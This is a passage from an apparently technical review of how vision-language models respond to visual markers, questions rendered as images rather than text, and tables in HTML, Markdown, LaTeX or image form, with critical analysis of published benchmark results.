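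Fine-tuning one copy of a model on red markers and another on blue ones, then testing both copies on both colors, would show whether red works better because it is familiar from training or because it is easier to see. Each copy should do better on its own color if familiarity is the cause, whereas both should do better on red if visibility is. Matching the contrast between marker and background would help separate color from visibility, as would asking the model where the marker is before asking about the object. Neither study included this experiment.

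It is also unclear how far these results apply to newer models, because nobody seems to have repeated the VPBench marker tests on models from 2026. *Harness Compilation* (2026) reports that, on its own selection of BLINK questions, GPT-5.5 scored 89.5% on the depth task and 78.7% on correspondence. These scores don't show whether changing the marker still causes flips.

### Training on many kinds of marker

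One way to prevent dependence on a single style is to vary the markers in training. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ViP-LLaVA*, did this with 520,000 training examples. They used eight kinds of marker: boxes, ellipses, points, triangles, arrows, scribbles, outlines and filled masks. The color, thickness, size, direction and transparency also varied. Each marked pixel was a blend,

new pixel = α × marker color + (1 − α) × original pixel

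so that a low α leaves the object visible through the marker. They also kept LLaVA-1.5's ordinary training examples without markers, which should help the model handle unmarked pictures.

The image encoder was CLIP, whose later layers tend to lose fine detail. Cai and colleagues therefore combined the output of an early layer, which retains shapes and edges, with the outputs of four later layers.

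On PointQA-LookTwice, a set of counting questions about a marked object, ViP-LLaVA-7B scored 71.3% and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 56.2%. The gap does not measure the effect of the markers alone, because ViP-LLaVA had also trained on 37,000 examples from the same dataset, while LLaVA-1.5 was tested zero-shot. Shikra-13B, which receives regions as coordinates, scored 70.3%, close to ViP-LLaVA-13B's 71.8%.

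Xu and colleagues later compared ViP-LLaVA with LLaVA-1.5 on new questions and concluded that training on marked images "offers no clear benefit". Their results are more favorable than that. They first tested whether models could detect, count, locate and interpret markers, then used each model's best marker on six practical tasks, such as recognizing emotions, medical conditions and buttons on a screen:

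| Model | Average on practical tasks | Tasks on which ViP-LLaVA did better |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2% | |
| ViP-LLaVA-7B | 49.1% | 4 of 6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.9% | |
| ViP-LLaVA-13B | 54.4% | 6 of 6 |

The conclusion rests partly on two tasks, street scenes and screen elements, where the smaller ViP-LLaVA did about three points worse. It also rests on the marker questions, where the larger ViP-LLaVA scored about seven points below LLaVA-1.5-13B overall. Most of that loss came from questions about whether a marker was present, on which ViP-LLaVA scored 61.4% and LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 98.8%. ViP-LLaVA did better on questions about a marker's rough location, scoring 87.7% to LLaVA-1.5-13B's 60.2%. Marker training thus seems to have improved some skills and damaged another, much as grounding-only training did in *AgroGround*.

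ViP-LLaVA's advantage on the practical tasks could also come from its additional training on questions about regions. A copy trained on the same questions with only red boxes would show how much the variety of markers contributed.

In another approach, the model places its own marks (*Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, 2026). The model first chooses what to mark. Software then draws any labeled marks in red on a separate white canvas, and the image encoder converts the canvas into extra visual tokens. These marks cannot hide anything in the original image, and the same software can draw them in the same style during training and inference.

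### How symbols help a model find objects

Markers can also help a model that had no special training on them. Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Grounding IDs*, drew three horizontal lines across a picture to divide it into four rows and put one of the symbols &, #, $ and @ beside each row. The prompt asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to list the colored shapes in the picture row by row, using the same symbols. For pictures with 20 shapes, the F1 scores were:

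| Where the rows and symbols appeared | F1 |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.21 |
| Prompt only | 0.39 |
| Picture only | 0.40 |
| Prompt and picture | 0.62 |

The prompt alone helped, probably because of its instruction to work through the picture systematically. Using the same symbols in the prompt and on the image helped much more.

Hasani and colleagues then looked for the reason inside the model. They used simpler pictures with one object in each of four rows and asked questions such as "What is in row @?" The model answered all of them correctly before any intervention. The researchers then ran the model on two pictures and saved its internal vectors. They inserted the vectors of an object from row @ of the first picture into row & of the second, but did not move the vectors of the symbols.

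If a green square is moved from row @ to row &, for example, the model still answers "green square" when asked about row @. Across the experiment, answers matched the object's original symbol 98% of the time and its new symbol 2% of the time. The object's vectors must therefore carry information about its original row's symbol, which Hasani and colleagues call a grounding ID.

In a stricter version, the second picture contained none of the first picture's symbols. When asked about row &, the model at first correctly answered that no such row existed. After the researchers inserted an object from row & of the first picture, the model named that object 86% of the time.

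The type of label mattered less than how the rows were laid out. With lines between the rows, F1 was 0.62 with symbols, 0.57 with numbers and 0.55 with letters. Numbers are surely more common than @ or & as row labels in training data, so familiarity with the labels cannot have mattered much here. This agrees with Hua and colleagues' finding that models could use invented labels such as "Dax". Moving the numbers from the left end of each row to the right lowered F1 from 0.57 to 0.46. Placing symbols directly on the objects, which is closer to set-of-mark prompting, gave an F1 of only 0.29, perhaps because the symbols covered part of each small shape.

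The method also improved accuracy on other tasks. With rows and symbols, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 29.7% to 53.0% on counting and from 30.0% to 52.3% on finding a target among other objects. GPT-4o's rose from 10.5% to 32.3% on counting and from 49.4% to 80.6% on finding a target.

For photographs, the researchers used a grid instead of rows, with mixed results. The share of GPT-4o's descriptions that mentioned an object not in the picture fell from 29.2% to 23.2%. But on questions about whether a randomly chosen object was present, Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 85.7%, while LLaVA-1.5's rose from 87.3% to 89.2%. With the grid, Qwen2.5-VL more often missed objects that were present. Many of the missed objects were large or lay across a grid line, so the lines can make a model overlook objects they cross, even though they help it search the picture.

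## Text given as tokens or as pixels

A user can supply a whole question as a picture, such as a screenshot or a photographed worksheet. Vision-language models often answer these questions differently than when the same words are typed, and usually less accurately.

### Two routes into the language model

The tokenizer splits typed text into words and parts of words. Each piece has its own vector in a fixed table, so the word "miles" starts out as the same vector in every question. A picture of the text goes through the image encoder, which divides it into a grid of patches regardless of where words begin and end. One patch may contain half a letter or parts of two lines. The resulting vectors depend on the font, size, color and position of the text.

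A question can also take more or fewer tokens as an image than as text. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) found that InternVL3-14B used about 1,600 visual tokens for questions that took about 160 text tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-32B used 104 visual tokens on average for small images of questions that took 142 text tokens.

The same language model then processes either set of tokens. A picture of text can lower the score if the model misreads a character, or if it reads every word correctly but forms different internal vectors than it would from text tokens. The model may also treat the question as one about an image and answer in a word or two, as is common in training data about images.

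### Five input modes

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on seven benchmarks in *Reading, Not Thinking*. Five contain only text: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (math word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The researchers rendered this text in black on a white 1280 × 720 pixel canvas. The other two benchmarks use pages from real documents.

The researchers compared five input modes:

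| Input mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Text only | The question and instructions as typed text |
| Image only | The question and instructions in one picture |
| Image plus instruction | The question as a picture and the instructions as typed text |
| One-pass transcription | The picture, with a request to write out its text and then solve the task in the same response |
| Two-pass transcription | The picture, with a request only to write out its text, followed by a new text-only query containing that transcript |

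Two-pass transcription separates reading from reasoning. If the model misreads a number, the error stays in the transcript and the second pass will probably fail. If the model reads correctly but reasons badly about pictures, the second pass should restore its score to the text-only level. In one-pass transcription, the model does both in one response.

The scores on GSM8K were:

| Model | Text only | Image only | Image plus instruction | One-pass transcription | Two-pass transcription |
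|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.83% | 96.51% | 85.14% | 77.86% | 68.16% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30% | 95.30% | 95.22% | 87.64% | 94.47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07% | 94.92% | 4.47% | 0.00% | 96.13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56% | 30.71% | 39.58% | 17.97% | 94.77% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01% | 42.53% | 49.51% | 0.00% | 87.87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48% | 24.79% | 20.24% | 18.50% | 20.17% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79% | 8.11% | 4.93% | 0.00% | 55.12% |

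On this benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when given the problems as images instead of text, and InternVL3-8B lost 35. Both recovered fully with two-pass transcription, so they could read the problems. The other five models did about as well or better with images.

Losses on the multiple-choice benchmarks were usually smaller. On MMLU, InternVL3-8B lost 26 points, while the other six models either improved or lost less than eight.

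### Scores that reading cannot explain

InternVL3-8B scored 10 points higher on its own transcripts than on the original text, and Pixtral scored 51 points higher. A transcript cannot contain more information than the text it copies, so some difference in wording or layout must have changed how the models answered or whether the scoring software could find their answers. The text-only scores are therefore an unreliable baseline for these two models.

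With the math problem in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 94.92% when the instructions were also in the picture and 4.47% when they were typed. Neither poor reading nor poor math can explain the difference, since the model had to read and solve the problem from the picture both times. The typed instructions told it to put "only the final answer" between two tags, so it may have answered without working through the problem. The software may also have failed to extract many answers. With typed instructions and the question in the picture, the model scored 91.30% on ARC, where the answer is a single letter.

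With one-pass transcription, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral scored zero on ARC, where guessing would give about 25%, so they must have given almost no usable answers. The prompt's transcription rules included an instruction not to interpret the text, so the models may have copied the question and stopped.

A similar test by van Sprang and colleagues supports this explanation. With a different prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 88.9% on ARC questions when it transcribed them first and 88.3% when it didn't. In Sun and colleagues' test, the same model's score fell from 89.42% to 34.47%. Transcribing a question before answering it evidently did not cause that drop.

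Two-pass transcription can fail for other reasons. GPT-5.2 solved 96.51% of GSM8K problems directly from the picture but only 68.16% in two passes. On HumanEval, three models scored zero in two passes, which Sun and colleagues attribute to lost indentation and spacing in the code. A low two-pass score therefore doesn't show that a model can't read the text, though a high score is good evidence that it can.

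### Pages from real documents

The results reversed on QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. All five models scored 10 to 34 points higher with images of the original PDF pages than with the extracted text. Sun and colleagues suggest that the models' training data included many such pages but fewer images of plain black text on a white canvas.

Their own control test gives this explanation only partial support. They also rendered the extracted text of the papers as plain pictures:

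| Model | Typed text | Plain picture of the text | Original PDF pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.92% | 70.47% | 77.25% |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.02% | 62.57% | 54.43% |

GPT-5.2 and InternVL3-8B both scored more than 18 points higher on plain pictures of the text than on typed text. With the original pages instead of plain pictures, GPT-5.2 gained another seven points, but InternVL3-8B lost eight. Because the plain pictures also lack the familiar look of a PDF, something else must have lowered the scores on typed text, perhaps the way the researchers extracted or presented these long papers.

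On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, four of the six models lost 6 to 12 points with screenshots instead of typed text, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 3.5. The largest reported loss, GPT-5.2's fall from 97.50% to 71.69%, may be a copying error, because the appendix also lists 71.69 as the model's score on a different measure, F1. The test had only 100 questions. The content also changed slightly, at least in the published example, where the passage is worded differently in the screenshot and the typed version.

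### Shorter answers to pictures

Some models may have done worse with pictures because they wrote shorter responses. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 618 characters in response to typed questions and 32 in response to pictures, while Pixtral wrote 115 and 23. The finding that image input makes outputs 5 to 19 times shorter comes from these two models. The upper figure is uncertain because the paper also gives 618 characters as the length of a single example.

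In that example, a hiker has covered 6 miles of a 12-mile trail in 2 hours and wants to average 4 miles per hour for the whole trail. When Qwen3-VL-8B was given the problem as text, it calculated that the hike must take 3 hours, leaving 1 hour for the last 6 miles, and answered 6 miles per hour. When it was given the picture, it wrote only "12".

Sun and colleagues, who call this a reasoning collapse, looked for its effects in 4,195 wrong answers. GPT-5.2 proposed categories of error, and human annotators reviewed them. Calculation errors made up 11.1% of errors on text and 16.7% on pictures. The shares due to wrong facts and faulty logic hardly changed, so the researchers conclude that picture input leaves knowledge and logic intact.

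This conclusion is too strong because the percentages are shares of errors, not of questions. If a model makes 100 errors on text and 200 on pictures, and 40% are factual in each case, factual errors have doubled from 40 to 80. The increase in calculation errors fits the idea that models skip their working, but the analysis doesn't rule out other kinds of damage.

### Training a model on its own text answers

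If a model reasons well about typed questions, its own answers can serve as training examples for pictures. Sun and colleagues call this method self-distillation. It has four steps:

1. Give the model about 7,000 typed training questions from GSM8K or MMLU and save its full responses.
2. Discard the responses whose final answer is wrong.
3. Render each remaining question as a picture and pair it with the saved response.
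4. Fine-tune the model to produce that response when it receives the picture.

The researchers used LoRA on the language model and left the image encoder unchanged. Training on GSM8K took about two hours on one graphics processor. Some of the results were:

| Model and training questions | Test | Text only, before and after | Image only, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.56% → 94.09% | 30.71% → 92.72% |
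| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | ARC | 91.72% → 91.47% | 91.04% → 91.89% |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | MMLU | 59.83% → 75.16% | 33.93% → 68.00% |
| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | MMLU | 59.83% → 73.99% | 33.93% → 72.45% |

Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictures of math problems tripled, with no loss on typed ones. Training only on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, also cut the model's gap between text and pictures on GSM8K from 62.85 points to 8.57. Scores on MMMU-Pro, a separate benchmark of college-level questions with images, remained largely stable.

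InternVL3-8B's score on typed MMLU questions rose by 15 points after training on grade-school math, which is unlikely to have taught it law or medicine. The model more likely learned to work through the questions or to give its answers in a form the software could score. Some of its 34-point gain on questions shown as pictures probably has the same cause.

The gap between scores on typed questions and on pictures can also shrink because a model gets worse at text, which is mostly what happened after Qwen3-VL-8B trained on MMLU. Its gap on that benchmark fell from 7.43 points to 0.47, but its score on pictures rose by only 0.72 points, to 71.73%, so its score on typed questions must have fallen from 78.44% to 72.20% or lower.

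Discarding wrong responses made little difference. When the researchers trained both the encoder and the language model, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.57% on pictures of GSM8K problems if they removed the wrong responses from the training data and 91.28% if they kept them. The method might therefore work on questions without known answers, at least for a model that already solves most of them. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

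### Checking that the model can read the text

A test called REST separates reading from answering in a different way. For each question, van Sprang and colleagues asked 15 models to transcribe the picture, then to answer the question as text, as a picture and as a mixture of the two. They always prompted the models to reason step by step when answering. The questions came from MMLU, ARC, GSM-Symbolic (new variants of GSM8K problems) and 150 new algebra puzzles. They left out long questions and those with mathematical markup.

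The main measure is consistency, the share of questions that get the same answer in all three formats. It ranged from 6.6% for DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. These figures include only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly. Adding the rest lowered consistency by at most 1.6 points, so transcription errors explain very little of the disagreement. However, a model that transcribes a text perfectly when asked may still misread it while solving the problem.

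A second measure, the failure rate, is the share of the questions a model solves in at least one format that it fails in another. On GSM-Symbolic, Phi-4 solved 85.9% of problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three, a failure rate of (85.9 − 36.7)/85.9, or 57%. GPT-5-mini's failure rate averaged 8.7% over the four sets of questions. Some of that could be random variation, because the researchers could not turn off its sampling and did not repeat identical questions.

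Text may have an advantage on well-known benchmarks because models saw the questions in typed form during training. The algebra puzzles were new, so they test this possibility. Each gives a few equations, such as 2A + B = 15, and asks for the value of another expression. Averaged over the 15 models, text scores exceeded picture scores by 6.1 points on MMLU, 7.5 on GSM-Symbolic and only 1.0 on the puzzles. Six models scored higher on the puzzles as pictures than as text.

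Van Sprang and colleagues conclude that models are inherently better at text and that familiarity with the questions is not the main reason. The average scores are consistent with a larger role for familiarity, but the puzzles contain very little text, and several models solved almost none of them in any format. A few models still did clearly better with text. Gemma-3-4B, for example, scored 75.2% on typed puzzles and 57.4% on pictures of them.

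### Fonts and colors

REST+, an extended version of REST, presents each of 1,085 MMLU questions as text and as ten pictures. Nine of the pictures combine three fonts with three resolutions, and the tenth uses colored text. InternVL3-14B had the highest consistency, at 72.1%. This figure is not comparable with REST results, because REST has only three versions of each question.

Sun and colleagues found that changing the font could shift accuracy by up to 47 points, while van Sprang and colleagues found differences of no more than 2% for most models. Both figures refer to accuracy, which rules out Sun and colleagues' suggested explanation that the studies differ because one measures accuracy and the other consistency.

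The choice of fonts more likely explains why the two studies differ. Sun and colleagues found the largest losses with a font that imitates handwriting. Their monospaced font and white-on-black text caused little loss, which agrees with van Sprang and colleagues' results. Van Sprang and colleagues also tested a cursive font, but they checked that it was legible even at the lowest resolution.

Models may struggle with handwriting because their training data included few questions written that way, or because handwritten letters are harder to tell apart. Neither study tested how much training on the handwriting font would reduce the drop in performance.

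Results with colored text are some evidence that familiarity is not the main factor. Most models in REST+ did better with red or yellow text than with black, even though black text is surely far more common in training data. However, each question appeared in only one of six colors, so each color covers about 180 questions. For a model that answers 140 of them correctly, a 5% improvement is only seven more correct answers.

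Low resolution had a clearer effect because it made some text unreadable for the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 transcribed 94.3% of questions perfectly at the highest resolution and 57.4% at the lowest, and its consistency fell from 76.3% to 53.6%.

### Replacing single words with pictures

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces a few words in MMLU questions, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of the objects and leaves the rest as text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and 19.6 on average.

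This is only partly a format shift, because a picture of an object doesn't mean exactly the same thing as a word. When two people chose the intended word from four options, they were right for 92.0% and 89.2% of the pictures. The researchers tried to remove unclear cases by keeping only the questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer after captions replaced the pictures.

Two control tests show where the loss comes from. The first restores the original words and adds blank white images of the same size, which makes the input equally long. The second replaces each word with a picture of the written word. Results for five of the nine models in these tests were:

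| Model | Typed text | Blank images added | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 93.8% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 92.3% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 71.0% | 70.2% | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7% | 71.4% | 69.0% | 52.3% |

Blank images changed accuracy by at most one point for all nine models, so longer input does not explain the loss with pictures of objects. Pictures of words lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 7.0 points for seven of the models, so most of their loss comes from identifying the objects rather than from receiving a word as pixels. The other two models, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and the smallest InternVL3, lost almost as much with pictures of words as with pictures of objects.

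Models trained to reason at length had an average gap of 10.1 points with pictures of objects, compared with 25.5 for other models. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not reliably help. It widened the gap by about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version. More reasoning may not help a model that has misidentified an object.

Training on similar examples helped more. Qwen2-VL-7B had a gap of 16.7 points after training on 116,722 conversations in which pictures replaced words, compared with 26.8 points for a copy trained on the same conversations as plain text.

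In a smaller experiment, they varied the kind of picture used in training:

| Additional training | Questions with pictures of objects | Reading words in images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 90.0% |
| Pictures of objects | 51.3% | 92.0% |
| Pictures of words | 43.9% | 92.7% |

Training on pictures of words improved reading but did not help with pictures of objects. Training on pictures of objects improved both, though it improved reading slightly less than training on pictures of words did. The training sets differed in size and content, so the table does not measure how much the mismatch alone reduces performance. It does show that training on one kind of picture may not transfer to another.

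### Internal vectors

A model might give different answers because it represents typed words and pictures of words differently. Van Sprang and colleagues tested this idea on the open models with 1,000 photographs, their text labels and pictures of those labels. They averaged the model's internal vectors for each input, then checked how often a picture's vector was closer to its own label's vector than to any other label's.

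Models that matched more pictures to the right labels also tended to give more consistent answers on REST. Stronger models may simply do better on both tests, so this correlation doesn't show that closer vectors cause consistent answers. The researchers propose training a model to bring the vectors closer together and checking whether its answers become more consistent.

Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, show why such an intervention is necessary, though their evidence is indirect here because they compared questions about sounds with matching questions about images. They trained simple classifiers on the internal vector at the position where the model outputs its answer, using three models that accept both sounds and images.

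One classifier predicted which of four options the model would choose. It relied on three directions in the vector, called the answer subspace. A second classifier predicted whether the model would give different answers to the sound and the image. It relied mostly on two directions outside the answer subspace.

When the researchers made large shifts to the vectors within the answer subspace, 83 to 100% of answers changed, but shifts along the two directions that predicted disagreement changed almost none. An internal difference can therefore predict disagreement without causing it. The same may be true of the distance between vectors for typed words and for pictures of words.

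Cho and Park also tested questions for which the sound and the image had led to the same answer. When they shifted the answer subspace for only one input, the answers disagreed in 77 to 100% of cases, compared with 5 to 25% when they shifted it for both. This result is nearly guaranteed, since changing one of two matching answers makes them differ, and it doesn't explain why the answers differ without an intervention.

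### Short answers or unfamiliar pictures

For Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B, short answers are the best-supported explanation of the losses on GSM8K. Both models could transcribe the problems and solve them from the transcripts, and both improved greatly after training on longer answers.

Short answers explain less of the gap between text and pictures in other models. Van Sprang and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in every format. On GSM-Symbolic, nine of their 15 models did better with pictures or lost at most 3.2 points, but the other six still lost 6.4 to 28.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fell from 79.4% on text to 50.5% on pictures, even on problems it had transcribed perfectly. The study doesn't report answer lengths, so some models may have ignored the request for step-by-step reasoning.

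The explanations also overlap, because a difference in representation can trigger a short answer. In one version of self-distillation, Sun and colleagues trained only the image encoder, and Qwen3-VL-8B's score on pictures of GSM8K problems still rose from 30.71% to 85.29%. The unchanged language model could already solve these problems, but the original encoder's visual tokens did not lead it to do so.

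Self-distillation trains a model on both rendered questions and long answers, so its success doesn't show which one the model had lacked. Training another copy on the same pictures with only the final answers would isolate the effect of familiarity with the pictures. A simpler test would be to ask the original model to show its working when it receives a question as a picture. Sun and colleagues recommend such prompts to users but don't report testing them.

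## Tables and other content in markup, notation or image form

Part of a table's meaning comes from its layout, because a number in a cell means little without its row and column headings. Markup languages differ in how well they record which headings belong to a cell, while an image of the table shows this by position. Position matters much less in an image of plain prose.

### One table in three markup languages

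Suppose a table gives a farm's yield in two years, and the heading "Yield (tonnes)" spans both year columns. In HTML, the language of web pages, the table could look like this:

```html
<table>
<tr><th rowspan="2">Farm</th><th colspan="2">Yield (tonnes)</th></tr>
<tr><th>2024</th><th>2025</th></tr>
<tr><td>North</td><td>12</td><td>15</td></tr>
</table>
```

In Markdown, a simpler markup for plain text files:

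```
| Farm  | Yield (tonnes) |      |
|-------|----------------|------|
|       | 2024           | 2025 |
| North | 12             | 15   |
```

In LaTeX, which scientists use to typeset papers:

```latex
\begin{tabular}{lcc}
Farm & \multicolumn{2}{c}{Yield (tonnes)} \\
 & 2024 & 2025 \\
North & 12 & 15 \\
\end{tabular}
```

The HTML version keeps the most structure. It records that "Yield (tonnes)" covers two columns and "Farm" covers two rows, and its "th" tags separate headings from data. The LaTeX version also records the wide heading, but a basic LaTeX table has no tag for header cells, and the blank cell under "Farm" could be mistaken for a missing value.

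Standard Markdown tables have one header row and no merged cells, so the third column has no heading and the years become the first row of data. A model that counts the farms in this table could reasonably answer two. The conversion has changed the content as well as the form, so a lower score on the Markdown version would not measure format shift alone. Writing "Yield 2024 (tonnes)" and "Yield 2025 (tonnes)" in a single header row avoids the problem in all three languages.

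### The same tables as text and as images

Ahsan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TABVERSE*, took 700 questions about 629 tables from five older datasets. They converted each table from one common record into HTML, Markdown and LaTeX, then made an image of each version. They tested models in three pipelines: a vision-language model with the image, the same model with the markup, and a text-only language model with the markup. This allows four comparisons:

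| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| One model, table as markup or as an image | Text or image input |
| One model, three kinds of markup | The markup language |
| One model, three images of the same table | The look of the rendered table |
| Text-only and vision-language models, same markup | Differences between the models, including their training |

The prompt asked for the answer alone, and the main score counts only exact matches. A second, relaxed score also accepts a longer response that contains the right answer. Averaged over the three versions of each table, the scores for seven of the 13 vision-language models were:

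| Model | Image, exact | Markup, exact | Image, relaxed | Markup, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55.1% | 57.6% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 49.8% | 53.0% | 55.1% | 58.6% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 48.2% | 46.4% | 52.5% | 55.1% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 42.1% | 37.3% | 52.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.0% | 49.3% | 42.7% | 54.5% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 28.1% | 18.3% | 30.8% | 36.0% |

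With exact matching, seven of the 13 models did better with markup and six with images. With relaxed matching, all except Ministral did better with markup. Several models therefore seem to have found the answer more often with markup than with images, but surrounded it with extra words. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that some models write much shorter responses to pictures, which helps here because the prompt forbids explanations. The relaxed score can be too high, however, because a response may mention the right answer along with wrong ones.

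The strongest models score low partly because of how Ahsan and colleagues chose the questions. Half are questions that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash together answered correctly in at most three of six attempts with images.

Extra words in the answers also explain much of the apparent difference between markup languages. Qwen3-VL-30B scored 45.3% with HTML and 39.7% with Markdown under exact matching, but 62.9% and 63.0% under relaxed matching. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, scores for the three languages differed by less than one point even under exact matching.

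Comparing against a text-only model gives a similar result. With exact matching, the text-only Qwen3-30B averaged 48.7% over the three languages and Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 42.9%. With relaxed matching, the averages were 61.6% and 62.2%. This fits Choi and colleagues' argument that training on images mainly weakens a model's control over its output, although the two models' training may differ in other ways.

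### Which row comes first

Markup made a much larger difference in a second set of tasks, which test whether a model can navigate a table. GPT-5.2's scores on some of the ten tasks, with the tables as markup, were:

| Task | HTML | Markdown | LaTeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the column with a given number | 94.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| Count the rows | 97.3% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Count the rows and columns | 98.4% | 87.3% | 29.3% |
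| Give the value at a given row and column | 86.0% | 34.8% | 17.2% |
| List the cells in a given row | 84.4% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 90.4% | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Nearly all of the gap between HTML and LaTeX comes from tasks that require counting or numbering rows. GPT-5.2 could usually count the rows of a LaTeX table, and it always counted the columns correctly when asked only for those. But when the question asked for both numbers, it was right only 29.3% of the time. This is more likely because the model was inconsistent about counting the header as a row than because it read the table poorly.

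Gemini 3 Flash shows the same problem with images. It counted the rows correctly for 97.8% of HTML tables given as markup but only 0.5% of the same tables given as images. A model that read the images badly would still be right sometimes, so a score this close to zero suggests a consistent error, such as always counting the header as a row.

Two of Ahsan and colleagues' checks support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 had to give a cell's row and column from an image, it got both numbers right only 3% of the time, but about 45% of the individual numbers were right. This is consistent with the model usually getting the column right and the row wrong. In the other check, GPT-5.2's accuracy at giving the value in a numbered cell rose by 52.7 points when they removed the rule that numbering starts at zero in the top-left corner from the prompt. The rule may have led the model to treat the header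 as row zero when the answer key did not.

As with coordinates, a model can find the right place and still be marked wrong because it numbers positions differently. HTML may help because it labels header cells, whereas Markdown only separates the header from the data with a line and basic LaTeX doesn't label it at all. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did best with HTML and worst with LaTeX, as this would predict, but several smaller models did slightly worse with Markdown than with LaTeX. All the models were already trained, so these tests measure sensitivity to markup, not how much performance drops when the format changes between training and inference.

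### Conflicting results on the best markup

Three other benchmarks each favor a different markup:

| Benchmark | Type of table | Text formats compared | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TeleTables* | Telecom standards, 28% with several header levels | HTML, JSON, Markdown | HTML for most models |
| *RealHiTBench* | Complex tables from public data sites | LaTeX, HTML, Markdown, CSV | LaTeX, on GPT-4 only |
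| *TabularMath* | Simple tables made from math problems | JSON, serialized text, Markdown | JSON and serialized text |

CSV separates the cells in a row with commas. JSON and serialized text repeat the column name beside each value.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because each benchmark compared a different set of formats. For example, only RealHiTBench included LaTeX, so the other two could not have shown LaTeX beating HTML.

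*TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 multiple-choice questions about tables in mobile network standards. It samples 16 responses to each question and scores the most common answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 85.6% with HTML, 85.4% with JSON, 84.0% with Markdown and 77.2% with images. Gemma-27B scored 81.0% with HTML and 53.8% with images. For both models, switching from text to images had a larger effect than changing the text format.

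They attribute HTML's lead partly to its explicit structure and partly to the large amount of HTML in web training data. They also suggest that two Llama models did best with Markdown because of their training data. Both claims about training data are conjectures. One Llama model got three more questions right out of 500 with Markdown than with HTML, and the other got two more, differences that could easily be chance.

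The way the questions were made may also favor HTML. The researchers derived the JSON and Markdown versions from the HTML, which could have introduced errors. They also had a model check the harder questions using the HTML and JSON versions and discarded any it never answered correctly.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 708 tables for *RealHiTBench*, with features such as several levels of headings and tables within tables. Models did better with these tables in LaTeX than in CSV, Markdown or HTML. The researchers expected CSV and Markdown to do poorly because simple separators cannot represent such structure. That could explain LaTeX's lead over those two formats, but not over HTML, which can also represent merged cells. Models drafted the reference answers from the LaTeX versions, and people then checked them. If the researchers scored the formats against these answers, LaTeX may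 have had a small advantage.

*TabularMath* (Tian, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved the numbers from grade-school math problems into tables with one header row. Markdown can represent such tables in full, so lost structure cannot explain the paper's results. In one example, a row lists a dance teacher's weekday classes, Saturday classes, students per class and price. Other teachers' rows and irrelevant columns make the numbers harder to find.

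JSON and serialized text still outperformed Markdown, and their lead grew with table size. In a Markdown table with 20 columns, the column names appear only at the top, so the model has to match the seventeenth value in a row to the seventeenth name. In JSON, each name appears beside its value. Wide tables may therefore be harder for any model to use in Markdown, even one that has seen plenty of it.

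After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on about 6,000 problems of this kind, its accuracy rose from 15.7% to 36.5% on the largest Markdown tables and from 39.7% to 53.6% on the smallest. They report these results for Markdown only, so it is unclear whether the gap between Markdown and JSON narrowed. The model may have become better at finding numbers in tables of any format.

Lost structure is a good explanation for poor results with Markdown on complex tables, and the distance between column names and values is a good explanation for poor results on wide tables. None of these benchmarks measures the effect of familiarity with a markup. An experiment could measure it by training one model on HTML and another on Markdown, then testing both models on both formats. Every table would need a single header row so that neither version lost information.

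### Images of large tables

The disadvantage of images also depends on the tables. On *TabularMath*, four of six vision-language models scored 0.9 to 3.1 points higher with text, while the other two scored 2.5 and 3.9 points higher with images. On the larger and more complex tables in *RealHiTBench*, GPT-4o checked facts correctly 60.3% of the time with text and 43.4% with images.

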